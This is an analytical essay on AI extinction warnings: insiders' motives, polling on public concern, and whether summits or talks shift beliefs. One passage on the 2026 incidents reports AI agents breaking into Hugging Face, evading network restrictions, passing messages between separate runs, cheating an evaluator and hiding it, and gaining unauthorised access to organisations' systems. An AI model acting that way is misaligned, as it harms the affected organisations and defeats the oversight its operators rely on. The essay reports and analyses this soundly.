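Critics have suspected since at least May 2023 that warnings of extinction are marketing. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion returned in September 2026 because Anthropic was weeks away from offering shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". Others share Marc Andreessen's theory that executives want regulation to keep out competitors.

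Coxon's best answer to doubts about his motives is the money he gave up. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still holds OpenAI stock, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its price. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. This is weaker evidence because nobody has asked him to do so.

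Not every departure is about extinction. Turner says he left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon deal that he believes broke the company's commitments. His resignation is evidence that he acts on his principles, but it doesn't indicate how strongly he believes his one-in-three estimate.

Hubinger's post would also be strange marketing, so the simplest explanation is that he believes what he wrote. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Investors might conclude from such a warning that the company has remarkable technology, but they might also expect governments to restrict it.

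A company's motives are harder to judge than an employee's. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. Those efforts are a good reason to distrust companies when they call for regulation, but they also count against Andreessen's theory, since a company that wanted costly rules to keep out competitors would presumably have supported the audits. Turner's proposal is even harder to explain as protection for large companies, because it would slow the biggest training runs and leave smaller firms alone.

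Readers still have reasons not to simply trust insiders. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of what she says because the company pays her. A researcher can be sincerely afraid while their employer profits from the attention, and can also be sincere but wrong.

### What volunteers cannot show

Some prominent people reject the warnings. Yann LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero. He was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, when the company's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also criticised the warnings when he addressed the Security Council. Like Coxon and Hubinger, both men chose to speak, so their opinions cannot show what most researchers think.

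Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If one in five of those 100 speaks publicly, and one in a hundred of the other 900 does, the public hears 20 warnings and 9 reassurances. More than two-thirds of the public statements would be warnings, although only a tenth of the researchers were that worried.

The bias could also run the other way, because employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of long off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading companies suggests more varied views. The researchers acknowledged the risks, but some were optimistic, some thought the technology was inevitable and some believed they were building a worthy successor to humanity. Those interviews do not provide percentages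 either.

Palisade says that its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, is Palisade's founder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he had come to believe the field needed more people to explain AI risk to the public.

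*Pacing the Frontier* has far more signatories, but signing it shows support for a policy, and a person could sign without thinking extinction is likely. Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign.

The AI Impacts survey is better evidence of what researchers typically think because the organisers invited them without knowing their views. Its latest median of 10% is similar to Hubinger's figure, but the survey question also covered severe disempowerment and had no time limit, whereas Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years. Someone who gave the median answer could therefore think extinction by 2036 very unlikely. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, so it also does not show whether Coxon was right about what his former colleagues believe.

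## How has public attention to the warnings grown?

In September 2026, 63% of Americans in one poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. In another, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Concern has risen unevenly since the first open letters, falling between 2023 and 2024 before increasing again, and more people worry about misinformation, jobs and what other people will do with AI than about extinction. People who have heard the warnings may not believe them, and those who do may still care more about everyday problems such as their electricity bills.

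### How much people hear about the risk

The 69% comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, twelve days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Ipsos asked about the calls for a slowdown, not about extinction, and some respondents may have overstated how closely they follow the news. The calls were only about a week old, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

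The number of polls is a rough sign that attention grew, because news organisations tend to pay for polls on subjects they are already covering. Between 13 and 30 September, POLITICO, CBS News, Reuters, The Economist, the Associated Press and Quinnipiac University conducted or released national polls on AI. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that the BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered Evan Hubinger's estimate, and Vox ran an article headed "The week the AI freakout went mainstream".

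Americans also have more direct experience of AI than they did two years ago. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and that about one in four adults now uses one daily.

### How many people believe it

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" concerned responses. It also includes a broader question, whether AI's effects on society will be negative. The 2023 figures are from YouGov (2023) for April and YouGov (2023) for November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the 36% for late 2024, YouGov (2025) gives the other figures up to June 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest.

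| When | People asked | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | – |
| Late 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | – | 46% |

The April 2023 poll came shortly after the letter calling for a pause. By 20 November, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, concern was three points lower. A fall that small could be mostly chance, but there is no sign that the summit made the public more worried. A year later, concern had dropped to 36%, perhaps because the shock of ChatGPT had worn off. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults.

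Concern about extinction then rose by six points between March and June 2025, which is only just large enough to be convincing with samples of this size. The share of people expecting AI to harm society rose by 13 points in about six months, which is stronger evidence. Neither change can be a response to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which came out in October 2025, or to the resignations of 2026.

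The next widely reported figure came from a different question. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing human intelligence, so at least 24% must have thought both of these likely. The two answers are compatible, since a machine could escape control without being cleverer than people, but some respondents probably just found each statement plausible when they read it.

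### What changed in September 2026

SmarterArticles writes that belief in the danger "rose on cue" after the September warnings. Its evidence is the POLITICO poll, but a single poll cannot show a rise, and the 53% figure from the previous October came from a different question.

Answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed less. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by March 2026. A later release with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put that share at 53%. Most of the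 shift toward negative views therefore came before the warnings.

Opinion on the pace of AI was also much the same before and after. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September and published in October. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The share who thought it was too fast had been 63% in a February Pew poll (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71% in a May YouGov poll.

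Concern has grown most clearly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 19-point rise among liberals can't all be a reaction to that month's events, because YouGov is comparing two dates more than three years apart.

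### How the wording changes the answer

POLITICO and Quinnipiac published polls two weeks apart that both asked whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The research firm Public First ran POLITICO's poll from 13 to 15 September, asking 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would someday destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, from the Russian news site 72news.ru, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

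The share who appear worried is therefore 37%, 63% or 73%, depending on the question and on which answers count as worried. Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but would probably tell POLITICO that the risk was very small. The two polls' results are closer for strong worry, with 37% telling POLITICO that the risk was significant or almost certain and 38% telling Quinnipiac they were very concerned.

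People may also worry more about a danger when a survey question names it. In early 2026, 41% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). In June 2025, 43% had been concerned about AI alone. The broader question also covers nuclear weapons, so it should have produced a clearly higher figure. AI researchers showed a similar pattern when an AI Impacts survey question mentioned loss of control.

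### How high people rank it

Extinction from AI has never been the public's main fear, even among threats to human survival. When YouGov asked about several possible causes of extinction in April 2023, at least four worried more people than AI did. In YouGov's early 2026 poll on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Roughly half as many were concerned about the end of the human race.

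Polls also find that people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI would harm people on its own, and an even larger share worried about misuse. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

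More people worry about AI causing job losses across the country than about losing their own work. In spring 2026, 64% of Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. That share was almost the same in July 2023 (35%).

AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of what Americans worry about. Gallup wrote the list and respondents couldn't choose a problem that wasn't on it, so the omission is weak evidence for the SmarterArticles blog's claim that people don't think of AI as a real priority. The survey also came six months before Coxon resigned.

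The blog's other main evidence is a march in London on 28 February 2026. The organisers called it the largest protest ever about AI safety, and about 300 people came. That is a tiny turnout for a danger that a majority claims to take seriously, but the march took place before the September warnings, so it doesn't show that people ignored them.

### The public and the experts

The public is much less optimistic about AI than the people who build it. In 2023, 68% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey thought good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. In spring 2026, 31% of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be positive, and 46% expected them to be negative. The questions differed, and the public answered about two and a half years later, but wording and timing are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

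Researchers and the public seem closer on extinction. In December 2024, half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the public, 46% called the risk of extinction moderate or significant. POLITICO didn't ask them for percentages, but someone who sees a 10% chance of everyone dying could reasonably describe it that way. The two groups may disagree more about how much good AI will do than about how bad it could get. Both rank misinformation near the top of their worries, well above extinction.

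Researchers' and the public's views on the speed of AI development looked more alike in autumn 2026 than in earlier polls. In December 2024, 34% of researchers preferred slower progress, while in February 2026, 63% of the public said AI was advancing too quickly. By autumn 2026, about 55% of researchers in the small Cybernews poll wanted slower development or a temporary halt, and 55% of the public in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing down would be a good thing.

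Some of the warnings come from leaders of AI companies, and most people don't trust them much. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. But in a POLITICO poll, according to SmarterArticles, about half thought the AI leaders who warned of disaster believed what they said.

### Polls outside the United States

Worry has also grown in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same week of warnings. POLITICO's September survey covered 12,407 adults in six countries. 72news.ru reports that 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany saw a risk in uncontrolled AI development. It has probably mislabelled these figures, because the American one matches the 48% who told POLITICO they wanted to pause AI development, while 63% of Americans saw at least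 a moderate risk. If the other figures also refer to a pause, Americans are about as cautious as Canadians and western Europeans. Spain was the exception, with 39.8% in favour of carrying on.

In Russia, the magazine Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18% called them definitely justified and 41% somewhat justified. These add up to 59%, although the newspaper gives the total as more than 60%. 31% thought the fears were exaggerated. The question was about loss of control, so the poll does not show how many Russians expect extinction.

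Among Russians, 68% of people over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60, so growing up with computers doesn't consistently go with being less worried about AI.

### Whether attention became politics

Some American politicians took up the risk of extinction before Coxon resigned. On 3 September, five days before the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill's penalties are modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work, according to SmarterArticles. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Chris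 Van Hollen, a Democrat, calling for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime".

When a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He said he was more concerned that the United States might fail to "win AI", and soon afterwards he called fears of extinction a hoax. The Republican-led House was in recess until November, so Congress had little chance to act before the midterm elections on 3 November.

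POLITICO wrote that its poll pointed to a "tech-skeptical realignment" of American politics ahead of those elections. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But it was unclear which party would gain from making AI an election issue, because about four in ten trusted neither party on the subject, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

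Democrats' and Republicans' views were also diverging. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, this had reversed to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. In late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov (2026)). By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought so, according to AP-NORC. Republicans may have been following Trump, though the reversal in confidence began before his September remarks.

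In POLITICO's poll, 72% of respondents on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI, based on totals from figures reported by The Blaze, a conservative outlet. The Blaze emphasised how closely the two sides agreed, but the gap was bigger than its article suggests.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had a clearer place in the campaign. Ortutay and Sanders report that they featured prominently in major races, and The Straits Times describes neighbours angry about noise pressing politicians to act. About 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centres, whichever party they supported, and many worried about water supplies and electricity prices. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres is separate from the fear of extinction and stronger than it.

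Practical politics probably explains much of this. A candidate can promise to block a particular data centre or make its owner pay for power. A candidate who promises to prevent extinction needs cooperation from Congress, a president who calls the danger a hoax, and perhaps China. Jobs fall in between, because voters can picture losing them but no local official can stop companies from automating work. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP story, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

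## Do conferences and warnings change what people believe?

A talk about extinction from AI can raise listeners' estimates of the risk the same evening, especially if the subject is new to them. It is much less clear whether summits change what researchers believe. AI researchers' estimates rose slightly in the year after the Bletchley summit, but so much else happened that nobody can attribute the rise to governments. Persuasion may explain even less of the public warnings, because many of the people now giving them seem to have had the same fears for years.

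### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues against building superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and for 13 minutes from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better at understanding what people want because they learn from human writing.

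In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's estimates of the risk before and after the event. They used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

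About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys in a way that let the researchers match their answers. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed where they were. The effect depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing about them.)

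| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares also describe the result as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look about three times as large as the mean does. Those figures are the midpoints of two answer ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a respondent who went from 59% to 61% would count as having risen by 20 points.

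The study had no control group. Some people might have changed their answer without hearing any talk, but such changes would normally go in both directions, and 29 against six is too lopsided to be chance. A bigger worry is that people who see the same question again after an hour of argument for a high number can guess which way the organisers expect them to move. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. The speaker whose persuasiveness was being tested is also one of the study's two authors.

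Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the higher estimates lasted.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024, and 70% of American voters in 2023. People who go to hear the author of a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than most.

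The result is consistent with what happened when superforecasters and worried experts tried for several months to persuade one another and failed. Those participants had mostly formed their views already, and at Harvard the people who knew the arguments best also changed their views least. A minister new to the subject may be more like the newcomers at Harvard than like a superforecaster, and if so, a summit could well change the minister's mind. But this is a guess, and the "expert" group was only ten people who chose the label themselves.

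### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics accept that warnings about extinction change what people think, but object that the change is for the worse. They argue that attention is limited, and that dramatic talk of extinction draws it away from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Companies may benefit, because a debate about future machines distracts from the products they sell today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this case and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". A House of Lords committee in Britain likewise said that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out a catastrophe (cited in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*). Sceptics were still making the objection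 in November 2026, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this argument that concerns ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, about present harms or about AI's benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

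People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point.

If headlines about existential risk distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read those headlines and people who read nothing.

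| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four results would normally look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Only the first result in the table, a small *increase* in concern about present harms, clearly survived the correction. Large distraction effects therefore seem unlikely, at least right after people read a few headlines.

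The ratings are hard to take literally. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact, which would mean that human extinction matters about as much as biased software. The experiments are better evidence of whether opinions changed than of how much people care.

The survey results also can't show what happens inside governments. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk higher, but a summit has two days and a ministry has a fixed budget, so attention to one subject can leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The summit series suggests that such trade-offs are real and can go either way. The organisers of Bletchley left bias and mass automation off their agenda, and the organisers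 in Paris made room for jobs and culture while dropping the companies' safety reports. Hoes is suitably cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, claiming only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Researchers before and after the first two summits

AI Impacts happened to survey researchers before the Bletchley summit and again after the Seoul one. The 2023 survey closed on 24 October, eight days before Bletchley opened, according to Grace and colleagues. The next took place in December 2024, about seven months after Seoul. Between the two surveys, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

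This looks a little like the Harvard study on a larger scale, and it has the same basic weakness. Measuring the summits' effect would require a similar group of researchers who could not have heard about them. Everyone who answered in December 2024 had lived through the same fourteen months, and much else happened in that time besides the two summits.

Most obviously, AI itself had improved. Companies released several generations of more capable models, including Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and researchers who use such systems at work could see the improvement without a summit declaration. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years earlier over the same period, which fits this explanation, although more capable AI does not necessarily make people more worried about extinction.

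The earlier survey is also an imperfect baseline, because Britain had already announced its summit in June 2023. Grace and colleagues mention the announcement as part of the background to their survey, along with ChatGPT and the two open letters of that spring. If the announcement affected researchers, the 5% already includes some of that effect. Answers to the general question barely changed between 2022 and October 2023, so the letters can explain the later rise only if researchers took more than a few months to absorb them.

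The two surveys also had different respondents, and a smaller share of the researchers invited replied in 2024. Some of the rise could therefore come from less worried researchers not replying.

Finally, the change may be smaller than it looks. Because people favour round numbers, the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, mentioning loss of control in the question made the same difference. The mean is a better guide, and it rose by 2.1 points. But individual answers vary so widely that a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about two points for that rise, if half of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in 2024 received the general one, as in 2023.

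The American public, however, became less concerned about extinction between Bletchley and late 2024. This makes a large general effect hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out an effect on researchers, since most Americans probably paid little attention to either summit.

### What governments would have done anyway

Summits may have had more influence on governments, since they left behind promises and organisations that others can examine. But some of these would have existed without the summits. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Bletchley. According to TIME, three leading companies had already agreed to let Britain's taskforce test their models. Rishi Sunak's concern about the risk predated the summit and helped cause it. By then, the European Union was also working on its AI Act, and several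 American companies had published safety policies.

The case is stronger that the summits sped things up and brought in reluctant participants. Without Bletchley, the United States might well still have set up a safety institute, but probably not that week, and an international network of institutes would have taken longer. Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai would have had less reason to promise safety frameworks without the public occasion of the Seoul summit. It is also hard to think of another occasion in 2023 when American and Chinese officials would have signed a text containing the word "catastrophic".

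The summit's effect is harder to judge in the case of the International AI Safety Report. The UN later created its own scientific panel, whose first report came out in July 2026, about two years after the interim safety report. The summit may have brought scientific advice forward by those two years, but the estimate is uncertain because the two efforts are connected. Yoshua Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the UN might have taken even longer without an example to follow. Overall, the summits probably gave governments some useful institutions earlier than they would otherwise have had them and got more people involved, but there is little sign that they created the concern about extinction risk.

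A government also doesn't have to share the concern about extinction to keep the institutions. Trump says he has no concerns about extinction, but TVW reports that his administration has a voluntary arrangement under which American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Testing for national security reasons gives officials much of the same information as testing for extinction risk would.

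### Advances in AI and the incidents of 2026

Two other causes seem to change beliefs more than the summits do, and one is progress that people can see for themselves. Bart Selman said in 2015 that researchers were changing their minds mainly because machine perception was starting to work. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports a similar account from Bengio of his own views, in which AI's abilities arrived faster than he expected.

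The other is the series of incidents in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) summarises what OpenAI's agents did in training and in tests between May and July. They broke into Hugging Face, got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

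The order of events favours these explanations. Insiders' warnings became more frequent and more alarming after the Paris and New Delhi summits, where the organisers gave catastrophic risk little room. If summits were the main source of concern, that concern should have faded. The Czech SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the debate had already intensified in July, after the Hugging Face attack and about two months before Jacob Coxon resigned.

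The effects of the incidents are harder to separate from those of the warnings that followed, because many of the warnings were about the incidents and newspapers covered them together. The best clue is that Americans' views of AI's impact on society barely changed between the August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls, so the week of warnings seems to have had little effect on those views.

There is even less evidence about researchers. The latest AI Impacts survey predates all the incidents. Playtech reports that in October's Cybernews poll, 30% of researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nobody had asked a comparable group the same question before the summer, so the poll can't show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds.

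### Changing a belief and admitting to it

Two days after Coxon resigned, Chivers reported that prominent AI researchers had backed him. The resignation probably made them more willing to speak, rather than persuading them.

Ten colleagues could all privately put the risk of extinction at 10% but differ in when they would say so. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second only if one other person has, the third only if two have, and so on. An outsider hears nothing until the first speaks. Then the other nine follow, and within a week the outsider has heard ten warnings, although none of the colleagues has changed their estimate.

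Real colleagues behave less neatly than this, but there is some evidence of the same process. Coxon had heard executives express more fear in private than in the press. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger wrote "We *really do* earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", which sounds like he was confirming an old opinion. Academics may also keep quiet for fear of ridicule.

Anonymous surveys offer a rough test of whether public warnings reflect a change in belief, because respondents can give an estimate without anyone's approval. Estimates hardly moved between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though more than 350 people signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, many of them signing such a text for the first time. If the signatures had reflected a wave of new belief, the anonymous estimates should have jumped too. The 2022 sample was small, so the surveys could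 have missed a modest change, but public statements clearly grew much faster than private estimates.

The warnings of September 2026 fit the same pattern. By December 2024, half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question had given extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Portfolio concludes that the fear behind the recent headlines is not new. That is fair for the wider field, but the survey can't show how long Coxon's former colleagues had been worried.

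Some people have changed their minds. Paul Christiano said that he *now* saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which suggests that his estimate had risen. Speaking out can also change other people's beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, both sceptics and worried experts said they would learn a lot if their peers changed their minds. But people can end up counting the same evidence several times. Someone who heard all ten of the imaginary colleagues would learn that worry was common among them, but nothing new about AI.

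Meetings can make an opinion respectable, as the closed conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar seem to have done among researchers, but they can also make it embarrassing. Britain's agenda made it normal for a minister to put "catastrophic" in a declaration. Fifteen months later the French hosts mocked the idea, and the word disappeared from the text, but probably few of the governments that had signed the first declaration had become less worried in the meantime.
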